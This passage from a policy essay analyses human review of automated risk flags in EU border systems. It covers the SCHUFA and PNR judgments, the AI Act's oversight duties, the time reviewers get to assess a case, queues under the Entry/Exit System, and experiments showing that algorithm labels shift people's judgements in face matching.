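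The defence that a system does not take the decisions can be true even when its use leads to harm. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which Palmiotto also cites, the risk-scoring system did not take the decisions either. The scandal still put thousands of families into debt, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

Palmiotto's article went through peer review just before the CJEU narrowed this gap in the credit-score case. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies lenders with a score that estimates whether a person will repay a loan. The company places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did, which is also how an ETIAS risk indicator works.

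A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

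The CJEU did not accept this. The German court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. Because the lender drew strongly on the score, the CJEU held that producing it was already an automated decision under Article 22. The judges were worried about a loophole. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally would not have the information to explain it.

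A later decision-maker therefore does not necessarily take a case out of Article 22. The Court relied on how closely the outcomes followed the scores. It did not quite rule on rubber-stamping, because the judgment does not describe what the lender's staff did or whether any of them looked at OQ's application. This helps anyone who wants to challenge a border system, because refusal rates are easier to obtain than evidence of an officer's reasoning.

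The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". A commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, raises the question of how to interpret the phrase in practice. The judgment gives little guidance beyond its reference to "almost all cases" in the dispute before it.

### Would a visa or ETIAS flag count?

Suppose 1,000 applicants trigger an ETIAS indicator for illegal immigration and have no other hit. If the National Units refuse 950 of them, the flag has much the same role as a low SCHUFA score, whatever reasons the officers record. If they refuse 50, the flag mainly causes delay, and it would be hard to say that it determined the result. If they refuse 400, the SCHUFA judgment gives little guidance. Nobody can know which of these figures is closest to the actual refusal rate until ETIAS is running.

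An authority with 950 refusals would need to show that its officers reached their view on evidence other than the indicator. They may have independently agreed with an accurate indicator, but accuracy alone looks like a poor defence, because the CJEU treated SCHUFA's scores as decisions without first asking whether they were accurate.

An applicant could also argue that the flag is decisive because people without any hit are never refused at this stage. This argument seems weaker, because the flag exposes her to possible refusal but an officer still has to find a ground for it. Delay is another possible "significant" effect, since a flagged applicant loses her immediate approval and may wait up to 29 days. That is an inconvenience for most holidays, but it could matter as much as a refusal to someone travelling to a funeral. I would not expect a court to base a general rule on such urgent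 cases.

ETIAS also divides knowledge in the way that worried the judges, because one office writes the indicator and another signs the refusal. When a consulate uses a tool built by its own ministry, a single authority holds all the information, so the loophole argument is weaker, though the argument from outcomes still applies.

If a flag did count as a decision, it could still be lawful, since EU or national law could authorise it. It is hard to read the ETIAS regulation as doing so, because it forbids National Units to decide automatically on the basis of a risk-indicator hit. A unit that refused nearly everyone with a certain flag would probably breach both that regulation and the law on automated decisions.

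When an applicant matches an alert for refusal of entry in the Schengen Information System, refusal always follows, but an official decided to create the alert. The refusal therefore does not rest solely on automated processing, and the applicant probably cannot rely on SCHUFA.

### What a reviewer of passenger data must do

Article 22 leaves the content of human review largely open. The CJEU was much more specific about passenger name records (PNR). Under the EU's PNR Directive, each member state has a passenger information unit that compares airline bookings with databases and with "pre-determined criteria". The European Commission describes these as search criteria that pick out passengers who fit "certain abstract profiles" (quoted in a Verfassungsblog post, 2023). The criteria are meant to find people the police do not yet know.

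The Ligue des droits humains, the Belgian organisation now challenging ETIAS, had asked Belgium's constitutional court to annul the Belgian law based on this directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading that relies heavily on human review. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), explains that the software produces so many false positives that the system's suitability "depends essentially on the proper functioning" of the human check.

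The judgment sets out what that check involves:

1. Staff of the passenger information unit review every match individually and by non-automated means, whether it came from a profile or a database.
2. The state lays down clear and precise rules for the review, and the unit sets objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.
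3. The unit passes a match on only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion, and not if it has reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.
4. The unit documents the processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful.
5. The authority that receives the match cannot take a seriously adverse decision on the automated result alone. Where applicable, it must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's.

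The last requirement is unusual and valuable because the law gives priority to the official's finding, whereas in many offices an official has to justify departing from the software. The second requirement would also fill an obvious gap in ETIAS, where the regulation requires an individual assessment without describing one.

It is less clear how reviewers can do everything the Court expects. They are supposed to exclude discriminatory results as well as mistaken ones, and the ban on discrimination covers neutrally worded criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A reviewer who checks matches one by one can hardly detect this, because each match may look reasonable even when the criterion picks out mostly people of one ethnic origin. That pattern would show only in figures covering many passengers.

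The judgment's reach is also limited because, according to the press release, authorities may not process PNR data to improve border controls or combat illegal immigration. A match can lead the police to question a passenger on arrival, but a border guard cannot use it to decide whether the passenger meets the ordinary conditions for entry. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* argues that this distinction is hard to maintain, because EU border control also aims to prevent threats to internal security and the screening takes place as people cross the border.

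### Self-learning systems

The PNR Directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The CJEU concluded that this rules out machine learning that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It added that if the software is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why it produced a match. Individual review could then become redundant, and passengers could lose their right to an effective remedy.

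Statewatch reads the judgment as excluding the use of AI to identify risk criteria, but that goes somewhat further than these words. Suppose a model finds patterns in past cases, analysts turn some of them into written rules, and the rules stay fixed until the analysts revise them. Nothing in that process changes itself without review. A neural network that the unit trains once and then freezes is a harder case. It may satisfy "pre-determined", since it doesn't modify its own criteria either, but a reviewer still can't tell why it flagged someone, so the Court's reasoning about opacity applies in full.

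None of this binds ETIAS directly, because the judges were interpreting a different law. But the right to an effective remedy comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also applies to ETIAS. If eu-LISA adds AI to the screening, an opaque model would be an obvious target for a court challenge.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem of "solely" because its main duties depend on what a system is for, so software that only advises an official can still be "high-risk". Annex III lists high-risk uses in migration, asylum and border control, including AI that assesses the security or irregular-migration risk of someone who wants to enter, and AI that helps officials examine visa applications. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people.

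The AI Act applies only to AI, so it may not cover the simplest ETIAS indicators, which need only list matching. Data protection law would still apply to them.

Article 14 concerns how developers build a system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
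- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a developer can comply partly by identifying measures for the user to carry out.

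The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of organisations that use the system, which include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people that they are subject to it. For law enforcement uses, the police directive governs what people are told.

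Of the five requirements for meaningful control, the law covers authority and override well and information fairly well, but it omits time. A border authority might have to provide time as part of "necessary support", but Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. That freedom also makes it unclear who must have the power to stop the system. The system must have a way to be stopped, but the border authority could reserve that power for a senior manager and leave the officers who notice the errors without it.

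### Two people for an identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies someone, typically at a distance, by comparing their face or other features with a database. The user may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". Border authorities can use this exception only if a law makes that judgement. But the article sets no test for proportionality and does not require a substitute, such as a second check for refusals only.

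Most travellers would not have benefited from the rule anyway. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport is verifying a claimed identity, which the Act does not count as remote biometric identification. The exception matters when a camera or fingerprint search matches someone to a watchlist. A false match can put the wrong person under suspicion, so a second opinion would be most useful here, but only if the second person did not see what the first had concluded.

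### When these duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III uses, including those at the border, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before that date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that developers can also keep supplying units of the same model while the design stays the same. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A consulate that starts using a risk-scoring tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

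The AI Act sets a separate timetable for AI components of the large EU databases whose laws are listed in Annex X, including the EES, ETIAS and the Schengen Information System. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, components that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. Because ETIAS has been postponed indefinitely, its AI components could miss this extension. Any component that first enters service after 2 December 2027 has to comply from the start.

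Article 22 and the PNR judgment apply already. For the next few years they will do most of the work.

### The UK, Canada and the United States

The UK has moved away from the EU's prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally permits solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometric data that identifies someone. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

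Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, are instructions to government departments. Canada grades each system from Level I to Level IV by its likely impact. The US memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI.

| | What triggers the duty | What the human must be able to do | Border uses outside the duty |
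|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the person asks, and consider their objections | No general exemption for immigration. In law enforcement, authorities can withhold safeguards on grounds such as national security if a human reconsiders the decision promptly |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Software that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV. At Levels I and II, the system may decide alone | National security systems |
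| US: memorandum M-25-21 | AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Oversee the system, intervene and be accountable. People affected should have access to human review where appropriate | National security systems, and uses for which the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver |

Suppose a visa officer reads a file, sees a high risk score and refuses the applicant. In the UK, the safeguards for automated decisions apply only if the officer's part was not meaningful. In Canada, the directive applies because the software assisted the officer, but the department's own answers to an impact questionnaire determine whether a human had to make the final decision. The American trigger is closest to SCHUFA because it depends on how much the decision rests on the output rather than on who signed it. But the applicant can enforce much less,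 because an agency can waive the practices for itself and the memorandum is not a statute the applicant can rely on as OQ relied on the GDPR.

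## Time to review a case

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the European guidelines on automated decisions set a minimum time for a review. In practice, the time depends on how many reviewers the authority employs and how many cases the software flags, so a ministry's promise of careful individual review does not by itself give officers more time.

### Minutes per case

The average time available comes from a simple division:

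minutes per case = (reviewers × working minutes × share of shift spent reviewing) ÷ flagged cases

A hypothetical border authority receives 100,000 applications a day. Its software flags 3% of them, so 3,000 need human review. The authority has 50 reviewers on duty, each working 7.5 hours, or 450 minutes. They spend 80% of that time reviewing cases and the rest in meetings, in training or waiting for slow computers. That gives 360 minutes per reviewer and 18,000 in total, or six minutes for each flagged case. If the flag rate rises to 6%, each case gets three minutes.

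The time available to review each case can halve without anyone deciding that it should. When an analyst adds one broad risk indicator, more cases need review, and the reviewers find out when their queue grows. ETIAS requires an advance workload estimate for watchlist entries, but such an estimate only helps if somebody then hires staff or narrows the entry.

Other safeguards take time from the same 18,000 minutes. If two people check every case separately, each has three minutes per case. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot blindly trust its selection. This is sensible, but 300 extra cases a day would cut the invented authority's average review time to just under five and a half minutes.

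The average also hides the difficult cases. Suppose nine flagged files in ten are simple name confusions that take two minutes each, and the tenth takes 40. The authority can just about cope with the resulting average of 5.8 minutes. If only three minutes per case are available, the simple files still take two minutes each, which leaves 12 for each difficult one. The average time has fallen by about half, but the time for difficult cases has fallen by 70%.

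None of this establishes how many minutes an authority needs. The Dutch draft gives no "ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context, and it adds that a decision with milder consequences may need less. It advises organisations to time real reviewers before deploying an algorithm, running through the process several times and using synthetic files if necessary. It also asks how many assessments each reviewer makes a day and whether there is a daily minimum, since a culture of targets can leave reviewers without enough time or discourage them from taking it.

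The regulator published the final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The regulator seems right not to set a universal review time, since five minutes could be enough for a name match and far too little for an asylum claim. The guidance's weakness is that an authority could measure the time its reviewers need and then not provide it.

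### Backlogs and deadlines

A backlog builds up even when reviewers have an average of six minutes per case and need all six. Cases arrive in bunches, some take longer than others, and reviewers can't save spare minutes from a quiet hour for a busy one.

The simplest queue model has one officer, cases that arrive at random moments, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If cases take up less than all of the officer's review time, then in the long run:

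average time from arrival to decision = average review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the officer's review time that cases take up. For a six-minute review, the model gives these results:

| Utilisation | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour |
| 95% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 10 hours |

Raising the busy share of an officer's review time from 50% to 80% adds 18 minutes to the wait, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds eight hours. Leaving a tenth of that time idle keeps the wait down to an hour, though a manager may see it as room for more cases.

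Fifty officers who share one queue do much better than this, because a case waits only when all of them are busy. The curve still turns steeply upwards, but at a higher workload. No way of organising the queue can stop a backlog growing once cases arrive faster than staff can review them. If the invented authority's flag rate doubles and its reviewers insist on spending six minutes on each case, they finish 3,000 of the 6,000 cases that arrive each day. After four days, a new case has 12,000 others ahead of it, which will take another four days to clear.

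Four days is also the usual limit for an ETIAS decision. An authority in this position can't meet such a deadline and also spend six minutes on every case. It is more likely to shorten the reviews than miss the deadline, because a missed deadline shows up in the statistics and may be unlawful, while a three-minute review can leave much the same file as a six-minute one.

Deadlines protect applicants from waiting indefinitely, so abolishing them would be a poor remedy for rushed reviews. But under the ETIAS rules, a request for more information leads to a new deadline, which gives a hurried officer a reason to request information she doesn't need.

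### Seconds at the passport desk

Border guards have much less time. Wagner quotes a 2014 Frontex statement that an EU border guard had on average "just 12 seconds" to decide whether a traveller was legitimate. That figure is now mostly of historical interest, since it predates the EES by more than a decade. It is also an average over all travellers, most of whom give a guard no reason to check further. Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that guards would get significantly longer to assess an automated system's results. That is plausible for a system that adds a message to the guard's screen, but he infers it from the general figure and has no timings for flagged travellers.

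In two laboratory experiments reported in *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (2016), Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues asked people to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. An on-screen display showed participants whether they were on course to meet a time target, which ranged from 10 seconds per pair down to 2. The time pressure rose or fell during the session in one experiment and stayed constant in the other. It reduced accuracy in both, but the point at which accuracy began to fall varied between 8 seconds and 2.

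Twelve seconds looks comfortable by that standard, but a guard can't spend all of it on the face because she also has to handle the passport, read the screen and perhaps ask a question. The experiments had no live traveller and no queue, so they can't establish a safe minimum for a real desk. They suggest that an authority should look for the point at which its own staff start making more mistakes.

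The participants also became more inclined to answer "same person" as the experiments went on, separately from the effect of time pressure. At a border, wrongly giving that answer lets an impostor through. More time per face may not correct this tendency, since it came with repetition, so how long an officer works without a break probably matters too.

People who take over from an automated system also need time to understand the situation. Wagner cites research on self-driving cars in which drivers took around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Reading a visa file is very different from driving, but a reviewer still has to work out who the applicant is and what the hit is based on before she can disagree with it. If that takes one minute, cutting a review from three minutes to two halves the time left for judgement.

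### Triage decides who gets the time

If the hypothetical authority divided its 18,000 minutes equally among all 100,000 applicants, each would get about 11 seconds, so some kind of triage is hard to avoid. The triage criteria then determine whose applications officials read properly.

The UK's visa streaming tool rated applications green, amber or red. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, which took the Home Office to court over the tool, said that applicants from a list of suspect nationalities faced more intensive scrutiny, waited longer and were much more likely to be refused. Even if the tool only allocated applications, as the Home Office maintained, it influenced how much time officials spent on each one and how suspicious they were of it, and both can affect the result.

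The Dutch foreign ministry had a similar system for short-stay visas. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *NRC* revealed in 2023 that the ministry had been profiling applicants since 2015, using variables including nationality, sex and age. Applicants with a high risk score went into an intensive track, which could mean further investigation and delay. The ministry's data protection officer had advised it to stop because of the risk of discrimination. As in the UK, an official still took the final decision.

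As with the ETIAS risk indicators, extra scrutiny can produce the evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose two groups of 1,000 visa applicants each include 100 people whose papers have a flaw that would justify refusal. Reviewers spend half an hour on each file from the first group and find 90 of the flaws. They spend three minutes on each file from the second and find 30. The refusal rates are 9% and 3%, so the first group looks three times as risky, though both groups have the same number of flawed applications. If the authority then uses refusal rates to update its risk scores, as the campaigners said the Home Office did, the first group will keep getting the longer reviews.

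An authority can test whether its scores identify flawed files by giving a random sample of fast-track files the same half hour of review as slow-track files. If reviewers find flaws as often in the sample as in the slow track, slow-track files had seemed more flawed only because they were reviewed more closely. The test takes reviewer time, which is probably why an office with a backlog would be tempted to skip it.

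### Queues and suspensions at the EES

Since the EES became fully operational on 10 April 2026, Europeans have publicly disputed what to drop when time runs out. Corry (2026), in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*, reports that processing a passenger takes 90 seconds, up from 20. Regula, a company that sells identity-checking technology, gives similar figures and attributes them to the airline association IATA. IATA has lobbied for looser rules, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a somewhat smaller increase would matter a great deal.

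In the queue model, if 36 travellers an hour arrive at one desk and each check takes 20 seconds, the guard is busy 20% of the time and the average traveller gets through in 25 seconds, including the wait. If each check takes 90 seconds, the guard is busy 90% of the time and the average rises to 15 minutes. The check takes 4.5 times as long, but the traveller's total time is 36 times as long. Real queues can be worse because a plane's passengers arrive all at once.

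Most of the added time seems to go into taking fingerprints and photographs and getting machines to work, with little spent judging the traveller, so a longer check is not evidence of a more careful one. A travel journalist quoted in Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains* said that passport scanners at the kiosks could take up to five minutes to read a document.

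In April, more than 100 passengers stuck in EES queues missed a flight from Milan to Manchester, according to Which?'s *Entry/Exit System update*. Sweney's *Call to suspend new EU border system in peak holiday period* (2026) reports that by July, airlines and airports were describing queues of up to five hours.

EU legislators had expected some of this. *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (European Parliament and Council, 2025) let member states suspend the EES at particular crossing points during the phased rollout, fully or only for biometrics, if systems failed or waits became excessive. Lisbon Airport used this power for three months from December 2025, after waits that reportedly reached seven hours (Newswav, *EU’s Entry/Exit System rollout delayed until September*).

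After the rollout ended in April, states kept a narrower power to stop registering biometrics at a crossing point, for at most six hours, when exceptional traffic made the wait excessive. They still had to record travellers' other data and, within six hours, notify the Commission and eu-LISA of the reason and duration. This power was to last 90 days, or 150 if fewer than 80% of the files from the rollout contained biometrics. It ran until 6 September, the longer period, which implies that fewer than 80% did.

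French border police paused the extra data collection at Dover on 23 May, when about 8,000 cars were booked for crossings, AltexSoft's *Europe Eases EES Checks as Dover Queues Warn of Summer Trouble* reports. In August, authorities were still switching the system off when it was overwhelmed, according to Macdonald's *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (2026).

The European Commission refused to suspend the Entry/Exit System for the summer. EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System* attributes the refusal to two reasons. Only about 20 of some 1,500 crossing points were in difficulty, and suspension could affect the calculation of how long travellers may stay. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because 20 busy airports and ports can handle a large share of all travellers. The second is a strong argument against suspending the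 whole system, since a missing exit record can make a visitor who left on time look like an overstayer. It is a much weaker argument against pausing only the biometric checks, because the guard still records the date of the crossing.

The Commission defended the EES with figures showing that border guards had refused entry to 43,728 people since the phased launch in October 2025. Of these, 16,383 lacked sufficient justification for their journey and 8,739 would have overstayed. Guards can usually check a traveller's justification by asking questions and looking at bookings, and identify an overstay by counting days, which suggests that these parts of a border check are worth protecting. The figures do not show how many refusals depended on a fingerprint or a face scan, so they are poor evidence that biometrics should be the last part of the check to be dropped.

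Without biometrics, a guard may miss someone travelling under a second identity. The next guard also has to enrol the traveller, so pausing biometrics only postpones part of the work. A pause still has an advantage over hurried review, because somebody decides on it openly, for a stated time and reason, and others can count how often it happens. Nobody notifies the European Commission when guards cope by asking fewer questions.

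The rollout rules also dealt sensibly with the gaps that suspensions leave in the records. National authorities had to disregard the automatic calculation of remaining stay and the automatically generated list of overstayers. Records from that period should not be used in automated ETIAS checks either, and authorities must bear in mind for years afterwards that they may be incomplete. These protections apply to records from the rollout and do not seem to cover gaps that arise if a country informally stops registering people now.

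That could happen, because the shortage of time outlasted the legal power to suspend. Nine countries, including France, Germany and Greece, had asked in a joint letter to keep the power, and the Commission had said that extended suspensions lacked a legal basis. When the power expired, Prague reported queues of 150 minutes. EU officials then informally let the nine delay full checks. By December the travel sector was still calling the waits "unacceptable" (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*). An informal arrangement relieves the queue, but it is worse than the expired rule in that it has no published limit on how long a pause can last.

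Airline groups and Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner responsible for migration, both put much of the blame on staffing. The airline groups complained of "chronic border control understaffing" and unresolved technical problems, according to Euronews (2026). Brunner said the system worked well and that many delays came from staff shortages and inadequate airport infrastructure. If they are right, adding desks and staff will help more than changing the legal text.

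Another option is to move work away from the desk. Liang (2026) reports in *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* that airlines and airports proposed six changes in October, including simpler biometric checks and wider pre-enrolment. An EU app already lets travellers upload a photo and answer the standard questions up to 72 hours before arrival, but Which? says it works only for Sweden and Portugal. Pre-enrolment seems the better way to save time, because it shortens the clerical part of the check without reducing the guard's time for judgement.

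### What a time requirement should specify

A useful rule on review time would cap reviewers' workload, let them pause the time limit on a case, and specify what happens to a case that nobody has reviewed. Requiring only that reviewers have "sufficient time" would change little, because every authority would say that its reviewers already have it.

The cap should be based on measured review time and leave some slack. Suppose trials show that the invented authority's cases take six minutes on average, and it wants them to fill at most 85% of review time. Each reviewer can then take 51 cases a day, and all 50 can take 2,550. If 3,000 cases arrive each day, the authority has to employ 59 reviewers or reduce the flag rate to about 2.5%. A broader indicator would flag more cases, so the authority would have to find more reviewers before adopting it.

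Limiting the number of cases each officer reviews works better than requiring a minimum number of minutes on each file, because an officer can leave a file open while she does something else. However, an authority may meet the limit by flagging fewer people, and it will then miss some it should have examined. A government that finds this security risk unacceptable can pay for more reviewers.

A reviewer should be able to pause the clock while she waits for evidence, when a database is down, or when a case turns out to be harder than it looked. Pauses need a limit, since an applicant whose case stays paused until after her trip has in effect been refused. The reviewer could record the reason for each pause and tell the applicant, and any pause longer than a few days could require a second official's approval. Applicants travelling for a funeral or medical treatment should go to the front of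 the queue.

The tolerable delay depends on where the review takes place. For online applications, an extra minute on each of 3,000 flagged cases a day adds 50 hours of work, enough to occupy a little over eight reviewers. The other 97,000 applicants don't wait, and a flagged applicant who applied a month ahead may hardly notice another day. Authorities therefore have little excuse for rushing reviews that take place before travel.

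Spending longer on every passenger at the border delays the whole line. If 300 passengers queue for ten desks, one more minute each adds half an hour to the wait of the last in line and uses five hours of staff time. Taking six of them aside for ten minutes each uses one hour of staff time, and it need not delay the rest if the airport has a separate room and enough guards to staff it without taking any from the desks.

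Some cases will still reach the deadline without a proper review, and the rules should set a default outcome for them in advance. The right default depends on what the software found and how easily someone can undo a mistake. When the only hit is a risk indicator, approval seems the better default for a travel authorisation, because the file contains no allegation against the applicant and a border guard can still turn her away. When the hit is a specific security alert, automatic approval would be reckless, and the case should go to a senior officer with a short, fixed extension. Nobody should remain in detention because an official didn't get to the file, so the default for detainees should be release unless a named official justifies continued detention by the deadline.

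The default outcome when review time runs out also affects how an authority staffs its offices. If unreviewed applicants are refused, the authority saves money by employing too few reviewers, and the applicants suffer for it. Default approval puts pressure on the authority instead, but people who expect to be flagged could apply during the busiest weeks and hope that time runs out. The authority can reduce that risk by keeping reviewers in reserve for peak periods and calling back applicants approved by default for review before they travel. It should also publish how many cases end by default each month, because a rising number would show that it has stopped reviewing some of the people its software flags.

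## What the reviewer sees and how it shifts judgement

Extra time helps a reviewer only if she has something to check. An officer who sees only the words "high risk" can accept them or reject them on instinct, and neither improves the decision. She needs to see where the flag came from. But the same screen also pushes her towards an answer, often before she has looked at anything else.

### Grounds for disagreeing

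Suppose again that the nurse from Leeds shares a name and birth date with a woman whom an SIS alert bars from entry. The officer needs to see the alert itself to compare birthplaces, passport numbers and any photographs. She also needs to know which fields matched, because a match on surname and birth date is much weaker than one that includes the passport number.

When a risk indicator produces the hit, the officer needs to see which combination of age, occupation and city triggered it, and what risk the indicator's designers wanted to predict. She may then notice that the nurse typed the wrong city. Nnawuchi and George (2025), in *Decoding accountability*, argue that human involvement is ineffective if the reviewer cannot understand the algorithm's reasoning, and that her intervention may even be misguided. That seems right, because an officer who overrules a flag she can't interpret is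 guessing, even if the guess favours the applicant.

The reviewer also needs to know what share of the system's hits are wrong, because its overall accuracy can mislead her. Suppose a face-search system compares 100,000 travellers with a watchlist that contains ten of them. It finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, which is about 100 people. The system has classified 99.9% of travellers correctly, but only nine of its 109 hits, or about 8%, are right. An officer who knows only the 99.9% figure will treat a hit as near proof, while one who knows the 8% figure will expect a mistake and look for it. Officers may never get the second figure for ETIAS risk indicators, since the Central Unit does not have to report it.

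Finally, the officer needs to know what information the software did not use. A letter from the nurse's employer confirming her leave is new evidence, but her steady job may not be if the indicator already includes her occupation. An officer who can't see the inputs may count the same fact twice, or dismiss a fact that the software was never given.

A screen that shows the details of a match helps the officer more than a red flag alone. It might show that the traveller's surname and birth date match an alert from Austria, that her passport number differs, that nobody has compared photographs, and that 8 in 100 hits of this kind concern the right person. The officer can then start checking at once. With only the red flag, the officer has to trust it or find a colleague who knows more.

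### A verdict on a pair of faces

Face matching gives unusually clear evidence of how an algorithm's output shifts judgement, because researchers know who is in the photographs. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports a May 2019 test of 376 paid volunteers in Maryland who were also taking part in a biometrics trial for the US Department of Homeland Security. The researchers excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces.

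The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain they were different people to absolutely certain they were the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that it came from a computer or from a human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

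| Label shown | Pairs of different people that volunteers judged the same | Pairs of the same person that volunteers judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the labels were wrong as often as they were right, but the kind of mistake did change. On these figures, if software wrongly passed 100 impostors whose faces were as hard to judge as these, reviewers with no label would stop 81 of them, and reviewers who saw the label "same person" would stop 75.

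Earlier researchers had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers:

sensitivity = z(correct matches) − z(false matches)

criterion = −½ × [z(correct matches) + z(false matches)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A lower criterion means a person needs less resemblance to call two faces the same. Sensitivity was 1.39 without a label, 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", and the margins of error overlapped. The criterion was clearly lower with "same person" (0.05) than with "different people" (0.27).

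The volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well as before, but the label changed how much resemblance they required. This looks like anchoring, in which people start from an answer they have seen and adjust it too little. In the middle of the scale, the label shifted answers by a full step, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". Telling officers to look harder probably won't fix this, because the volunteers were still looking at the faces.

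It also made no difference whether the label came from a computer or a person, even though 18% of the volunteers asked about other people did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% for computers. A colleague's earlier verdict can therefore anchor an officer as much as a computer's can, which is a good reason to hide it from a second reviewer.

### Better than unaided, worse than the software

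The labels in Maryland were no more accurate than chance, but real face-matching software is usually right, so following it should improve people's accuracy. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that the answers of a simulated face recognition system raised people's accuracy by 0.73 to 1.46 standard deviations, a medium to very large effect. However, people with the aid consistently did worse than the system would have done alone.

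They lost ground in two ways. Participants often failed to correct the system's mistakes, even when it erred only on the pairs that people find easiest, which more than 89% get right. They also overruled many of its correct answers. The effect on a team's results follows from simple arithmetic:

team's correct decisions = software's correct decisions + errors the reviewer corrects − correct outputs the reviewer overturns

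When software is accurate, a reviewer who wrongly overturns even a small share of its correct outputs can cancel the benefit of the errors she catches. Suppose the software gets 930 of 1,000 cases right. If a reviewer corrects 30 of its 70 errors but also overturns 40 of the 930 correct outputs, just over 4% of them, the team gets 920 cases right, 10 fewer than the software alone.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found a similar pattern with a real face-matching network that was right about 93% of the time. In the first of their three experiments, 94 students judged 192 pairs of faces. They did better with the network's answers than without them, but when an answer was wrong, they did worse than with no help. As a group, they never outperformed the network.

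Thirty of the 94 people beat the network's accuracy on the pairs they judged without help, and 40 did so when they saw its answers but were not told how accurate it was. Each person judged only 48 pairs in each condition, so some of this must be luck. Still, an authority that tested its staff and gave the hardest comparisons to the best of them might gain more than from redesigning the screen.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

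Distrust was stronger in the Joint Research Centre's experiment with 1,411 hiring and lending professionals working in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment in full.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, which was tripled, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality to predict how an applicant would perform, and the "fair" kind left them out.

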